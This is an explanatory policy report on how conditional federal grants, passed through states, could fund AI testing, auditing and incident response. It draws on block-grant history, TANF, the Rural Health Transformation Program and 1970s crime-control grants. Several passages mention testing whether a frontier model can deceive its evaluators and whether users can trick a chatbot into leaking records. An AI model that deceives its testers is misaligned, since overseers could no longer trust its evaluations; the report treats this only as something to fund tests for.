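# Conditional federal funding for AI safety work passed through states and other intermediaries

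## How federal money reaches AI safety work through intermediaries

Conditional federal funding is money that the United States government gives to another body on terms that the body accepts by taking it. The recipient is often a state. The Congressional Research Service's *Block Grants* (2022) gives a projected total of $1.2 trillion in federal grants to state and local governments for fiscal year 2022. States award much of this money in turn to cities, universities, nonprofits and firms. The federal government could fund AI safety work in the same way, meaning research, testing, auditing, incident response and oversight meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It could also fund AI compliance work, which means meeting AI rules or standards or checking that others meet them. Funding such work through a state or another body raises the question of who decides what the money buys.

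Several bodies in turn decide how federal money is used, and the type of grant determines how much discretion each one has. An intermediary, which federal rules call a pass-through entity, receives federal money and awards some of it to others. A subrecipient receives money from the intermediary and does the work. In a formula grant, a rule in the law, such as population share, sets each recipient's amount. In a discretionary grant, the federal agency chooses the recipients, usually by competition, though the definition in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) also allows awards without one. A categorical grant pays for a narrow purpose set by the funder, while a block grant covers a broad field and lets the recipient choose most of the uses. Block grants usually go out by formula and most categorical grants by competition, but the Congressional Research Service warns that the types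 overlap. A condition is any requirement that the recipient accepts to get or keep the money.

### A $10 million grant, step by step

Suppose Congress creates a program for AI testing, auditing and incident response in state and local government, and one state receives $10 million a year. The program is hypothetical, but the amount is realistic. The *State and Local Public Sector Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Valerie Foushee, would authorize $500 million a year for state and local technology, including AI, with half distributed by population and half by need. A state with 2 percent of the population and, as determined by the Commerce Department, 2 percent of national need would receive $5 million from each half.

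Congress sets the purpose, the total and the method of division, and it can also set part of the route the money takes. A pass-through requirement makes a state hand on a minimum share of its grant. Foushee's bill sets that share at 70 percent, which must go to local governments. Under the same rule, the state in the invented program would have to pass on at least $7 million of the $10 million. Congress then depends on the federal agency to report what happened. Foushee's bill requires one briefing for congressional committees within four years of enactment.

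The federal agency writes the terms of the award, and the state reports to it. Where the statute leaves the choice open, the agency can use a cooperative agreement instead of an ordinary grant. Unlike an ordinary grant, a cooperative agreement provides for the agency's "substantial involvement" in the work, according to CustomsMobile's *Definitions*, a reprint of the federal text. Under the rule in CustomsMobile's *Subrecipient and contractor determinations*, the agency "does not have a direct legal relationship with subrecipients or contractors of any tier", but it must monitor how well the state oversees the first tier of subrecipients. If a city wastes the money, the agency ordinarily has to take the matter up with the state.

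The state technology office makes the largest choices in this example. It awards $7 million to the state's biggest city to test the AI systems that the city buys, awards $2 million to the state university for research on testing methods, and keeps $1 million for its own staff. The city and the university report to the state office, and federal terms also apply to them unless the award or the rules provide otherwise. eCFR's *Requirements for pass-through entities* lists the state's duties, which include telling subrecipients the terms, judging the risk that they will break them, and reading their financial and performance reports. It lists site visits only among the tools that "may be useful". The federal agency will learn that the city received $7 million, but it may never learn that a county hospital system with riskier software also applied, or why it lost.

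The city spends $3 million on its own staff and $4 million on a testing firm, which is probably a contractor rather than a further subrecipient. A subrecipient makes program decisions and is responsible for following program rules. A contractor sells a similar service to many buyers in a competitive market, and signing the contract does not by itself subject it to the program's requirements. No single factor decides the classification, and the body passing on the money must give the substance of the relationship more weight than the agreement's title.

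The firm reports to the city. Suppose it checks the city's benefits chatbot for wrong answers but not whether a user could trick it into revealing another claimant's records. The city reports one system tested. The state adds that system to forty others, and the federal agency tells Congress that the state tested forty-one. These reports are all accurate, but from the city's onward they omit the gap in the test. The university branch has a similar weakness. Professors choose the research questions, and a state office without AI specialists can confirm that they spent the $2 million as budgeted but will struggle to judge whether the questions were worth asking.

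Federal money can also replace spending the recipient would have made anyway, which is called supplanting. If the city had already planned to spend $1.5 million of its own on AI testing and moves that sum to road repair once the grant arrives, its accounts will show $4 million of federally funded testing, but the grant will have increased testing in the city by only $2.5 million.

### Four kinds of condition

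A funder that dislikes these losses can attach conditions, which fall into four kinds.

Conditions on use limit what the money may buy. Examples include the 70 percent rule and earmarks, which reserve a set part of a grant for a named purpose. In the hypothetical program, Congress could have earmarked $1 million of the state's share for testing whether outsiders can manipulate AI systems. That would have set aside money for the test the chatbot never received.

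Procedural conditions govern how the recipient plans, buys, reports and keeps records. General federal rules already impose many of them. For example, a subrecipient must let the intermediary and auditors see its records and financial statements. These conditions help a safety funder only if someone designs the reports to show what a test covered.

Conditions on the recipient's own spending are meant to prevent supplanting, which is using federal money to replace money the recipient would otherwise have spent. A matching requirement makes the recipient add a set amount of its own money to each federal dollar, and a maintenance of effort requirement makes it keep its own spending on the purpose at or above a past level. For example, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main federal cash welfare program, requires states to spend at least 75 percent of what they spent in fiscal year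 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service, a state that falls short loses a dollar of the next year's grant for each dollar of the shortfall.

Conditions on the recipient's laws or policies reach beyond the funded project. In a mild version, Foushee's bill would have the Commerce Department check whether each state has a chief data officer, keeps certain data policies, and follows the latest cybersecurity and risk management frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A state that failed the check would keep its grant but could have to set aside up to 15 percent of it to fix the problems. An executive order of December 2025 took the harsher approach of withholding money, making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)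 recounts.

### What the money could pay for

Testing the AI that public agencies buy is the least disputed candidate for this funding. A state could pay a laboratory to test a Medicaid chatbot or a traffic system before an agency signs the contract. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the White House's 2026 legislative framework would override many state AI laws but still let states set rules for their own use of AI. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on the most capable AI systems, would also leave state procurement rules in place.

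A second use is staff for an office that receives incident reports and acts on them. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires companies to report critical AI incidents, and Governor Gavin Newsom's November 2026 plan would extend disclosure to cases where developers lose control of a system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). New York's attorney general is hiring lawyers for a unit that will enforce the state's AI laws, and Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes the unit as apparently the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI.

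States could also pay for audits or for checks on the auditors, which Newsom's plan treats as a separate problem. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. A grant for state audit or incident offices would be much less useful under the original wording.

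Federal money for university research could also pass through states, but it can go to universities directly. AIP's *AI Cyber Grid Protection Resilient Development Act of 2026* (2026) tracks a House bill that would fund national laboratories and universities to build secure testbeds for simulating AI-related attacks on the power grid. A federal agency would judge the proposals itself, with no state office in between.

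No public evidence as of early December 2026 shows a dedicated federal grant to states for AI safety work. A small program could still exist without press attention, and the definitive place to check is the Assistance Listings, the government's catalogue of its aid programs. But the proposals suggest a gap. Foushee's bill covers technology at large, and in *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity*, the Federation of American Scientists asks Congress to create a $55 million pilot for ten states. Congress had also not passed a general AI law that might have included such a grant. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that states were still acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. California and New York are already building AI offices without a dedicated grant, so later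 federal money could replace some of their own spending.

### Reasons for and against an intermediary

Supporters of state-run grants argue that state and local officials know local needs better than federal administrators do, and that voters can more easily see and punish state and local officials' mistakes. The first point is strong for AI in public services. A county benefits office knows which decisions its software influences and what its clients do when the software fails. Local knowledge helps much less in determining whether a new frontier model, one of the largest and most capable systems, can deceive its testers. The answer doesn't vary by state, so fifty offices studying the question separately would mostly duplicate one another's work.

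Another advantage of working through states is that they already have procurement offices, auditors, attorneys general and public universities, which a new federal agency would need years to match. But their AI expertise is limited. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2024 survey in which six in ten public-sector professionals named the AI skills gap as their biggest obstacle to using AI tools. An office that cannot hire people to use AI will have trouble hiring people to test it, so a grant would have to build that capacity before it could do much to improve safety.

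Passing money through states can also build political support, because states are more likely to cooperate with a program they help run. Governors of both parties are asking for a role in AI policy. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) sets out principles meant to create a shared approach among states and influence the next Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the panel Keith covered that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose trials give Congress examples to build on. Congress needs comparable results to do that, and the chain above does not ensure them by itself. Critics of block grants point out that such programs often have no uniform federal requirement for data on spending and outcomes. If each state defines a "tested system" differently, Congress will have no way to rank the results.

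Critics also expect states to steer money toward recipients with political influence. The Congressional Research Service collects mixed evidence on this. Studies of the Community Development Block Grant found that politics swayed at least some local officials. Congress's audit office compared earlier categorical programs with the block grants enacted before 1981 and found no consistent difference in how well they reached poorer people or minority groups. That finding applies poorly to AI safety because researchers could count the poor households that money reached, but nobody has a settled measure of a city's need for AI testing. Foushee's bill would have the Commerce Department run a survey to estimate states' technology needs. Congress can consult a longer record in the crime-control grants it sent through state agencies from 1968.

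The savings that supporters promise are also doubtful. There is no definitive evidence that turning categorical grants into block grants cuts total administrative cost, and some scholars think it only shifts the burden from federal to state and local offices. In the hypothetical funding chain, the state office spends a tenth of the grant on its own staff before any testing begins.

David Walker, then of the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a federal body that studied relations between levels of government, told Congress in 1981 that block grants suit fields where national and state aims agree and where Washington is satisfied that states know best how to set the lesser priorities. Testing the AI that county agencies buy meets these conditions fairly easily, but testing frontier models mostly does not. *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*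 (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that governors favor a similar division, in which Washington would oversee risks of national and international scope and states would govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee. California and New York complicate this division because they have their own frontier laws and are hiring or planning for the work. A formula that pays every state by population would treat them like states that have barely begun.

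## What block grants and categorical grants let the funder control

*Safe Streets Reconsidered* (1977), the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' study of the federal crime-control grants, lists five features that distinguish block grants from categorical grants, including payment by formula. Each feature gives the recipient a decision that the funder could otherwise make. The hypothetical state with $10 million a year for AI testing, auditing and incident response illustrates the control the funder loses with each one.

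Because the grant is broad, Congress no longer decides how much each activity gets, and the state could lawfully spend all $10 million on incident response staff and none on testing. Recipients also have substantial discretion to identify problems and design programs for them. A state whose officials worry about employees pasting confidential records into chatbots will build its program around that, even if federal officials consider manipulated benefits software the greater danger.

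Block grants keep federal planning, reporting and administrative requirements to the minimum needed to protect national goals. The funder therefore gets less information and has less chance to correct a bad program early. The statutory formula gives recipients some certainty about their income but stops the agency from moving money from a weak program to a strong one. Eligibility rules are fairly specific and tend to favor general-purpose governments (states, counties and cities). When they do, a university laboratory or nonprofit testing group gets money only if one of those governments chooses it.

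### From revenue sharing to project grants

The Congressional Research Service ranks six forms of grant by how much say federal officials have over who gets the money, how freely the recipient may use it, and how many conditions come with it. Block grants fall in the middle. The table lists the six forms from least to most federal control and adds what each would mean for AI testing.

| Form | How the money moves | What it would mean for AI testing |
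|---|---|---|
| General revenue sharing | By formula, with few limits on purpose | A state could pay for testing or for roads |
| Block grant | By formula, for a broad field | A state could choose testing, audits or staff |
| Open-ended reimbursement | According to what an eligible program costs | A state that ran more eligible tests would receive more |
| Formula categorical grant | By formula, for a narrow purpose | Every state would have to spend its share on testing |
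| Formula-project categorical grant | By formula to states, then by local competition | Cities would apply and the state would choose among them |
| Project categorical grant | By federal competition | A federal agency would choose each project |

General revenue sharing, the loosest form of federal grant, began in 1972 and ended for states in 1980 and for local governments in 1986. The Congressional Research Service counted 22 funded block grants in fiscal year 2022, worth about $59.1 billion, or 4.8 percent of federal grants to state and local governments. Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, is an open-ended reimbursement grant.

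### Taking single decisions back

Congress can start with a block grant and then take back particular decisions from the states. An earmark sets how much a state must spend on a purpose, and a cap limits how much it may spend. Neither lets the funder choose the project, so a state that must spend $1 million on checking whether outsiders can manipulate its AI systems could hire an excellent laboratory or a poor one.

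Congress tends to add such limits as a program ages. In 1995 its audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, examined 11 block grants and found that Congress had added or changed caps and set-asides in nine of them, 58 times in all. Congress often did so because it worried that states were neglecting national needs. It had also added limits to the crime-control grants in the 1970s.

A pass-through requirement gives the funder back control over how a grant is split between a state and its local governments. The crime-control law eventually set a different share for each state, equal to local governments' part of the previous year's non-federal spending on law enforcement, so where cities and counties had paid 60 percent, they got 60 percent of the grant. The state could still decide which cities and counties received it. In the education block grant of 1981, Congress took that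 decision away too, requiring states to pass 80 percent of the money to local school agencies according to enrollment, with an adjustment for children who cost more to teach. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that favored block grants, objected in *Why Block Grants Work* (1982) that such rules left states as little more than a conduit.

Matching requirements influence whether a state funds a project at all. A state that has to add its own money will be more reluctant to approve a project it thinks useless, so the funder gets some quality control without reviewing projects. The strength of this check depends on what counts as a match. Crime-control officials distinguished a "hard match" in cash from a "soft match" of staff time or facilities, and a state can provide a soft match with employees it was already paying.

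Plan approval gives the funder some control before it releases any money. Each year every state sent a comprehensive plan to the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration (LEAA), the Justice Department agency that ran the crime-control grants, which could attach special conditions to the plan or to the grant. A discretionary set-aside gives the funder more control, because it keeps part of the appropriation and chooses the projects itself. LEAA divided 85 percent of its main program money among states by population and awarded the other 15 percent at its own discretion. With the same split, a $500 million AI program would leave $75 million that federal officials could spend on work no state had reason to fund.

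The funder can also score states on policy promises and give more money to those that score well. This method has the widest reach because the promised laws apply even to people and firms that have no part in the grant.

### When a state should decide

Besides local knowledge, the economic case for leaving these decisions with states rests on differences among places. If residents of one county depend on a benefits chatbot and residents of another on software that controls traffic signals, a uniform testing program will suit neither. The economist Wallace Oates gave the argument its standard form in 1972. If a central government can offer only a uniform level of a service, local choice does at least as well, provided that the benefits stay within each locality and central provision is no cheaper.

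AI safety work often fails the first proviso. Let *b* be a project's benefit to the whole country, *c* its cost, and *s* the share of the benefit that goes to the state paying for it. The country gains whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but the state gains only when *s* × *b* is greater than *c*. Suppose a test of whether a frontier model can deceive its evaluators costs $1 million and is worth $5 million nationally. A state with 2 percent of the population and 2 percent of the benefit would pay $1 million for something worth $100,000 to its residents.

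Matching money can close this gap in principle. If the federal government pays a fraction *m* of the cost, the state compares its share of the benefit, *s* × *b*, with its share of the cost, (1 − *m*) × *c*. It then makes the same decision as a national funder when *m* equals 1 − *s*. In the example, the federal share would have to be 98 percent. A half-and-half match would leave the state paying $500,000 for its $100,000 of benefit, so it would reject the projects that a national funder has most reason to want.

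A block grant does not solve the problem either, because the state still ranks possible uses of the federal money by what its own residents get. Suppose the state has $1 million to spend on any AI safety work and can choose between the frontier test and a test of a benefits chatbot, which also costs $1 million. The chatbot test is worth $1.5 million, nine-tenths of it to people in the state. Residents would therefore get $1.35 million in value from the chatbot test and $100,000 from the frontier test. The state picks the chatbot test, though the frontier test is worth more than three times as much to the country.

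These figures are invented, and the real contrast is less stark. Many states may buy the same vendor's software, so a flaw found by one state is useful for the others to know about. A funder can cheaply make sure they find out by requiring states to publish their test results. States also consider more than this arithmetic. California and New York, for example, passed frontier AI laws whose benefits reach well beyond their borders. But those laws place much of the cost on developers, whereas a state would have to pay for a testing laboratory from its own budget.

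Fifty state offices would probably duplicate one another's work on frontier testing, which also casts doubt on the second proviso, that central provision is no cheaper. The theory also assumes that the state wants what the funder wants. A state courting AI companies may prefer to train its employees to use AI rather than pay for audits that could embarrass an investor. Better local knowledge doesn't solve that problem, so the funder has to earmark the money for audits or award it directly.

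### The record of later block grants

The largest single experiment came in 1981, when the Reagan administration proposed to merge almost 100 categorical programs into seven block grants. These would require no annual reports, state matching money, maintenance of effort or applications. The administration asked for 75 percent of the programs' earlier funding and expected savings on overhead to cover the rest. Congress instead passed nine block grants, worth about $7.6 billion in fiscal year 1982, and kept many of the conditions. "We got the cuts, but not the flexibility," Governor James Thompson of Illinois told state legislators.

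Thompson's complaint about cuts was premature. Congress's stopgap spending laws cut the programs by only 10 percent, and state budget officers estimated in February 1982 that spending had fallen by an average of just 0.5 percent, according to *Why Block Grants Work*. The states had also gained more freedom than Thompson acknowledged. Congress dropped the matching requirement from two of the grants and let states move money out of four of them. By the spring of 1982, 26 states had shifted money from the energy grant, which helped poor households pay for heating, into social services. Heritage took this as evidence that states had found a surplus and put it to good use, but it is equally evidence that Congress lost control of money it had voted for heating.

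The White House budget office estimated that the new application rules for the 1981 block grants would save states 5.4 million hours, an 83 percent cut in paperwork time, and states expected to spend at least 40 percent less on audits and compliance reports. These were first-year forecasts, and no firm evidence of an overall saving followed. The General Services Administration estimated that administration took only 5 to 15 percent of spending under the old categorical grants, so even eliminating it entirely could not have made up for a 25 percent funding cut.

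A 1986 Urban Institute study by George Peterson and colleagues, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that states had not used their new freedom to shift money away from the poor, as critics had predicted they would. The critics' predictions about funding were more accurate. Five block grants from the 1980s lost real value between 1986 and 1995, while total federal grant funding rose by 66 percent. A 2003 analysis of 11 block grants found an average real decline of 11 percent. Funding for the Community Development Block Grant, which dates from 1974, fell from about $48 per person in 1978 to about $13 in 2006 after inflation.

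Pietro Nivola offered a political explanation at a Brookings Institution forum in 2003. Categorical grants tie together the groups that benefit, the congressional committees that authorize the money and the agencies that hand it out, all of which defend the program. They also give members of Congress more chances to claim credit. A block grant's benefits are spread across many uses that vary from state to state, so fewer people regard it as theirs. Defenders of formula funding point out that it lets states plan ahead, but this is true only if Congress maintains the amount.

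Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the cash welfare program, is an example of both the shrinking and the drift in use. Congress created it in 1996 with a fixed annual sum and no adjustment for inflation. The fiscal year 2022 appropriation was still essentially the original amount, about $16.5 billion, although consumer prices had risen by more than 80 percent. The minimum that states must spend, called maintenance of effort, has also lost value because it is still set in 1994 dollars, at $10.4 billion a year for all states together.

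States meanwhile moved the money away from cash assistance. In 1997 about 70% of TANF spending, federal and state combined, went to basic cash aid. By the early 2020s the share was under a quarter, or about half with work programs and child care included. States spent much of the rest on child welfare services, preschool and other programs that fit the law's broad purposes. Some of the decline was to be expected, because far fewer families were receiving cash aid, and child care does help parents work. But caseloads fell partly because of states' choices about who could get help and for how long. Most of this spending was lawful, which is a problem for a funder with a narrower aim. An AI safety grant whose purposes included "responsible adoption of AI" could likewise end up paying mostly for adoption.

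### The Rural Health Transformation Program

The Rural Health Transformation Program, which Congress created in July 2025, allows a block grant's broad range of uses but gives the funder much tighter control. It provides states $50 billion over five years, though the same law cut federal Medicaid spending by far more. Only states may apply, and each must spend on at least three of 11 permitted uses, which range from preventing chronic disease to buying AI tools for rural hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the program through cooperative agreements, so its staff take part in the work. According to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), states choose the subrecipients but must show CMS their selection criteria and get its approval for the spending. CMS also caps several uses. Payments to health care providers, for example, may take no more than 15 percent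 of a state's award.

CMS also divides the money in a hybrid way. By law, it splits half equally among the approved states, which include all 50. It allots another quarter using measures of need, such as rural population, that it calculated once for all five years. The last quarter depends almost entirely on how CMS rates each state's projects and policies. According to *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, policies alone account for $3.8 billion, or 8 percent of the program's funding.

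Under the funding notice, CMS's *Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025), a state that already has a favored policy can get full credit for it in the scoring. A state that promises to adopt one gets half credit in the first year and full credit once the policy is in force. If the state misses the deadline (the end of 2027 for most policies, the end of 2028 for two), its points for that policy drop to zero and CMS takes back the money awarded for them. The grant does not pay for the policy change, and states may decline to promise anything.

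A state's promise to repeal or loosen its certificate-of-need laws affects, on average, less than 1 percent of its total award. These laws make health care providers prove that a community needs a new facility before they build it. CMS gives repealing or loosening them a weight of 1.75 percent when it divides the scored and need-based half of the fund, which is $5 billion a year. That comes to $87.5 million a year, or an average of $1.75 million per state, while the average state's total award is about $200 million.

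States have nevertheless made promises. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, said that half of them had pledged to require the presidential fitness test in schools, according to Barn Raiser's *States Race To Launch Rural Health Transformation Plans*. Six states said in their applications that they would revisit their certificate-of-need laws, and in April 2026 Tennessee passed a bill to phase out most of its remaining rules over four years, according to CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws*. The money may have sped up Tennessee's decision, but this is weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind, since legislators in several states had been trying to end these laws for years. Florida made no new policy commitments and still received slightly more than the average state, according to WUSF's *Florida awarded $203.8 million in second year of federal rural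 health grants* (2026). Its award fell by $6.1 million from the first year, the largest dollar drop of any state, but CMS has not tied the drop to policy.

CMS has given itself broad powers to reclaim money. A state that breaks its agreement has 90 days after notice to fix the violation. After that, CMS may withhold future payments and recover past ones, including money from the half of the funding that it divides equally among states. If the violation affects a state's score, the amount is proportional to the points involved. For other violations, CMS decides case by case. The law rules out administrative and judicial review of these decisions. Recovered money goes to the Treasury, while money that a state fails to spend becomes available to other states. Nobody yet knows how strictly CMS will penalize broken policy promises, because the first deadline for keeping them is a year away.

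So far CMS has shifted little money between states. Every state's second-year award was within 4 percent of its first, according to KFF's *Second-Year Rural Health Fund Awards Per Rural Resident Continue to Vary Widely* (2026), probably because three-quarters of the fund is fixed. The scored part has also been less dependable for states than the equal share. CMS missed its October 31 deadline for announcing the second-year amounts, which it blamed on an additional administrative requirement, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America's Health* (2026). Each state's equal share of $100 million was available on time.

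A state's promises in its application can also fail in the legislature. Wyoming's application included a state-sponsored health insurance plan called BearCare, which federal officials approved but state lawmakers then declined to fund, according to CBS News' *States face pushback on their rural health transformation plans* (2026). CMS warned that states could lose money if they made major changes to approved plans. But it had required only a governor's endorsement, and in many states the legislature must pass a bill before anyone can spend the federal money.

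## What states did with the federal crime-control grants, 1968–1980

States spent federal crime-control grants for more than a decade, while nobody yet knows how they will use the rural health money. Researchers asked nearly every state agency involved in the crime-control program how the money was used. Congress created the grants in the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, the first federal program designed as a block grant from the outset. *The Safe Streets Act*, a short account by Stenberg, the official who managed the main study of the program, reports that grants to state and local agencies had reached about $4 billion by fiscal year 1976.

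### Why the money went through the states

President Lyndon Johnson had proposed a program closer to a categorical one. Under his 1967 bill, the attorney general would have made grants to states and directly to cities and counties of more than 50,000 people, and recipients would have had to raise their own criminal justice spending by 5 percent a year. Attorney General Ramsey Clark argued that states had almost no experience of local policing and that federal officials had a duty to ensure that federal money served federal purposes.

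Many members of Congress feared that an attorney general who chose which police forces got money would end up running a national police force. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, wanted to send the money through a state agency. Everett Dirksen, his counterpart in the Senate, argued that crime spreads beyond the place where it starts, so a governor had to coordinate the response. Both chambers adopted block grants through floor amendments. The House Judiciary Committee had already struck the 5 percent rule, which would have been a strong protection against recipients using federal money to replace their own spending.

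Clark was right that the states were inexperienced. When the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations surveyed the state agencies in 1975, only seven directors said that anyone in their state had done comprehensive criminal justice planning before 1968. But 95 percent of the cities and counties that replied hadn't done any either, so paying them directly would not have avoided the problem.

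### Planning, action and corrections money

The money came in three main streams, named for parts of the act. Part B paid for planning. It gave each state $100,000 plus an amount based on population, which together could cover up to 90 percent of the cost of the state's planning agency. The state had to make 40 percent of this money available to local governments. Part C, the main program, paid for the projects themselves, called "action", and was split 85–15 between block and discretionary grants. Part E, which Congress added in 1971, paid for prisons, jails and other corrections work. Half went to states by formula and half at LEAA's discretion.

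Governors usually set up the state planning agencies and appointed all or most members of the agencies' supervisory boards. A typical board included police, court and corrections officials, local politicians and members of the public. In 43 states, regional planning units formed another layer between the state and its cities and counties.

A police department that wanted a grant usually wrote the application itself, often with help from a local or regional planner. The regional unit reviewed it, and then the state agency's staff checked it against the state's annual plan and LEAA's rules and sent it to the board with a recommendation. State agencies estimated that the process took 18 weeks on average, from drafting to the arrival of the money. Congress tried to speed it up in 1973 by making approval automatic if a state took longer than 90 days. Only three states reported having to fund a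 project this way, but some local officials complained that state agencies now returned applications over minor faults to avoid missing the deadline.

This planning and review used part of the grant. In fiscal year 1976, Part B accounted for $60 million, or 11.5 percent of the block money under the three parts. The share was more than 20 percent in thinly populated states such as Alaska and Vermont. The Commission considered 11.5 percent a low estimate because it left out state matching money and the Part C money that some states spent on planning. LEAA spent another 2 percent on its own administration.

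### How the Commission gathered its evidence

Between March and November 1975, the Commission's staff sent questionnaires to all 55 state planning agencies (including those of the territories and the District of Columbia), 460 regional planning units, and every city and county with at least 10,000 people. Fifty-one of the state agencies replied, as did 74 percent of the regional units, 44 percent of the cities and 30 percent of the counties. Researchers also analyzed LEAA's database of grants and spent a week or two in each of ten states, where they interviewed 483 people.

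This is an unusually broad study of a grant program, but most respondents either ran the program or received money from it. The staff also developed the state questionnaire with the association of state planning administrators, whose members answered it. The database covered more than 92 percent of the Part C block money that states had awarded since 1972, but LEAA had little confidence in its earlier records. The figures are therefore least reliable for the first three years, which drew much of the criticism.

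### Police, courts and corrections

States gave the early money mainly to the police. In their 1969 plans they set aside 79 percent of action money for police programs and 14 percent for corrections. According to LEAA's records of actual awards, the police share of Part C block money was 66 percent in 1969 and 36 percent in 1974. It was 43 percent in the incomplete figures for 1975, which is why Stenberg describes a fall from two-thirds to about two-fifths. But the program grew so fast that police awards still rose from $15 million in 1969 to $181 million in 1973.

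The Commission listed several explanations for the early pattern. Congress was worried about riots, many police forces were badly equipped, and some observers suspected that states were repaying police chiefs and sheriffs for supporting the program. States also had little time to write their first plans, and police departments could prepare applications faster than anyone else. The Citizens League (1970), a civic group in Minnesota, described the first two years there as a "transfusion of new money" for projects that criminal justice agencies had developed to improve their own operations. The group liked the flexibility of block grants but wanted the state to use them to reorganize criminal justice. A state that had to commit an AI grant within a few months would probably also favor agencies and vendors with a purchase ready.

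Congress responded with Part E, over the objections of the state planning directors. In 1970, before Part E money existed, the police share of Part C had already fallen to 49 percent and the corrections share had risen from 10 to 22 percent. The corrections share reached 28 percent in 1971 but fell back to 22 percent by 1974, even though the law required states to maintain their Part C support for corrections to receive Part E money. The Commission could not tell whether states were using the earmarked Part E money to replace Part C spending on corrections.

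States also varied widely around the national averages, as block grants are meant to allow. Police received 22 percent of the block money in New York and at least 60 percent in Alabama, Nevada, New Hampshire and the Carolinas.

The police received 42 percent of block awards between 1969 and 1975, well below their 58 percent share of state and local governments' own criminal justice spending in 1973. This is partly evidence against some critics' claim that the supervisory boards simply divided the money according to who already had power. But the comparison is biased in the boards' favor, because most police spending goes on salaries and the act discouraged using grants for those.

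### The argument over equipment

The 1968 act's limit on salaries may help explain the program's best-known embarrassment, its purchases of police hardware. States could spend no more than a third of any action grant on pay, so police departments had good reason to ask for radios, vehicles or training instead of more staff. By early 1970, most of the action money was going to public safety, especially to training and to equipment and communications systems for local police. In a series of studies published around the time of the House hearings that year, critics questioned whether states were competent to run the program and complained that too little money reached high-crime areas or any part of the criminal justice system besides the police.

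States then limited their own discretion. Of the 45 planning agencies that answered a question about this in 1975, 87 percent had adopted policies that excluded some activities and encouraged others, and bans on equipment and construction were among the most common. Maryland refused to fund police departments that fell below the state's minimum standards. Louisiana and Georgia refused to fund local governments that did not take part in the national crime reporting system. The states imposed these conditions on their subrecipients without federal orders, and intermediaries in an AI program could do the same. A state could, for example, refuse to pay for testing in any city that did not report AI incidents.

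From 1973, Congress also required recipients to match grants in cash, which made wasteful projects more expensive for them. Of 46 state agencies, 27 said requests for construction money then fell, and five of these said the requests had stopped. Some directors thought local officials now examined projects more carefully before applying, but most saw no general change in applicants' behavior.

The Commission concluded that over the first seven years only a small proportion of the money had gone to equipment and construction, and most had paid for services. This is compatible with the critics' findings, because the grants for 1969 and 1970 made up only about a seventh of the block money that LEAA allotted through 1973. Even heavy spending on equipment in those two years would have had little effect on the total. Small places also kept buying equipment for longer. Towns and counties with fewer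 than 10,000 people received 43 percent of all local awards but only 13 percent of the money, and the Commission noted that they sought it particularly for equipment and training. They received more than 24,000 grants, averaging about $6,000 each. A federal agency could hardly examine so many, and neither could most states.

### Whether the money followed crime

Large cities complained that states shortchanged them. Compared with other cities, at least, they received a share of the money in line with their reported crime. Cities with more than 100,000 people had 45 percent of the city population and 57 percent of reported city crime, and they received 57 percent of the block money awarded to cities.

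The complaint was stronger about the division of money between cities and counties. Cities accounted for 83 percent of reported crime but received only 52 percent of the block money that went to local governments. Counties often run jails and courts and provide services to small towns, which explains part of the gap. When the Commission combined the two, it found that cities and counties with more than 100,000 people had 54 percent of reported crime and received 50 percent of the money. On this measure, states did not badly neglect high-crime areas. But the measure relies on crimes reported to the police, which may be only a small part of all crime. It also doesn't show whether a small grant does more good when spread in proportion to crime or concentrated in a few places.

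Twenty-one state planning agencies fixed each region's share in advance, usually by a formula based on population and crime, while 22 did not. An official in one urban state said that spreading the money "only encourages mediocre projects". States thus faced the same choice between formula and discretionary grants that the federal government had faced.

Local knowledge influenced these decisions less than supporters of block grants had hoped. Only 22 state agencies said their spending always or usually reflected statistical analysis of crime and the justice system, and another 22 said it did so only sometimes. Some agencies lacked data, and in others decision-makers were reluctant to use it.

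### Block money and discretionary money compared

Part C combined a block grant with a discretionary fund, which allows a rare comparison of two ways to spend money under the same law. The table gives figures for 1969 to 1975 from the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration's grants database.

| Part C money | Block grants | Discretionary grants |
|---|---|---|
| Share to state agencies | 35% | 42% |
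| Share to cities | 33% | 35% |
| Share to counties | 30% | 15% |
| Share to private nonprofit agencies | 3% | 7% |
| Share for police | 42% | 38% |
| Share for courts | 14% | 18% |
| Share for corrections | 24% | 12% |
| Share for projects spanning several parts of the justice system | 12% | 26% |
| Of the money to cities and counties, share to those with over 100,000 people | 50% | 77% |

Federal officials used their discretion mainly to concentrate money on large cities. Much of this money went through one program, begun in 1972, that gave eight cities about $124 million to reduce burglary and violent crime by strangers. Federal officials also gave nonprofits more than twice the share of funds that states did, which matters for AI safety because some of the relevant expertise is in independent testing groups. Their lower share for corrections probably means little, because LEAA had separate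 discretionary money for corrections under Part E.

Discretionary money did not always go where the problems were greatest. The 18 smallest states, counting the District of Columbia as a state, had 7 percent of the population but received 16 percent of the money. This was probably because LEAA used part of the fund, which was meant for national priorities, to supplement small states' formula grants.

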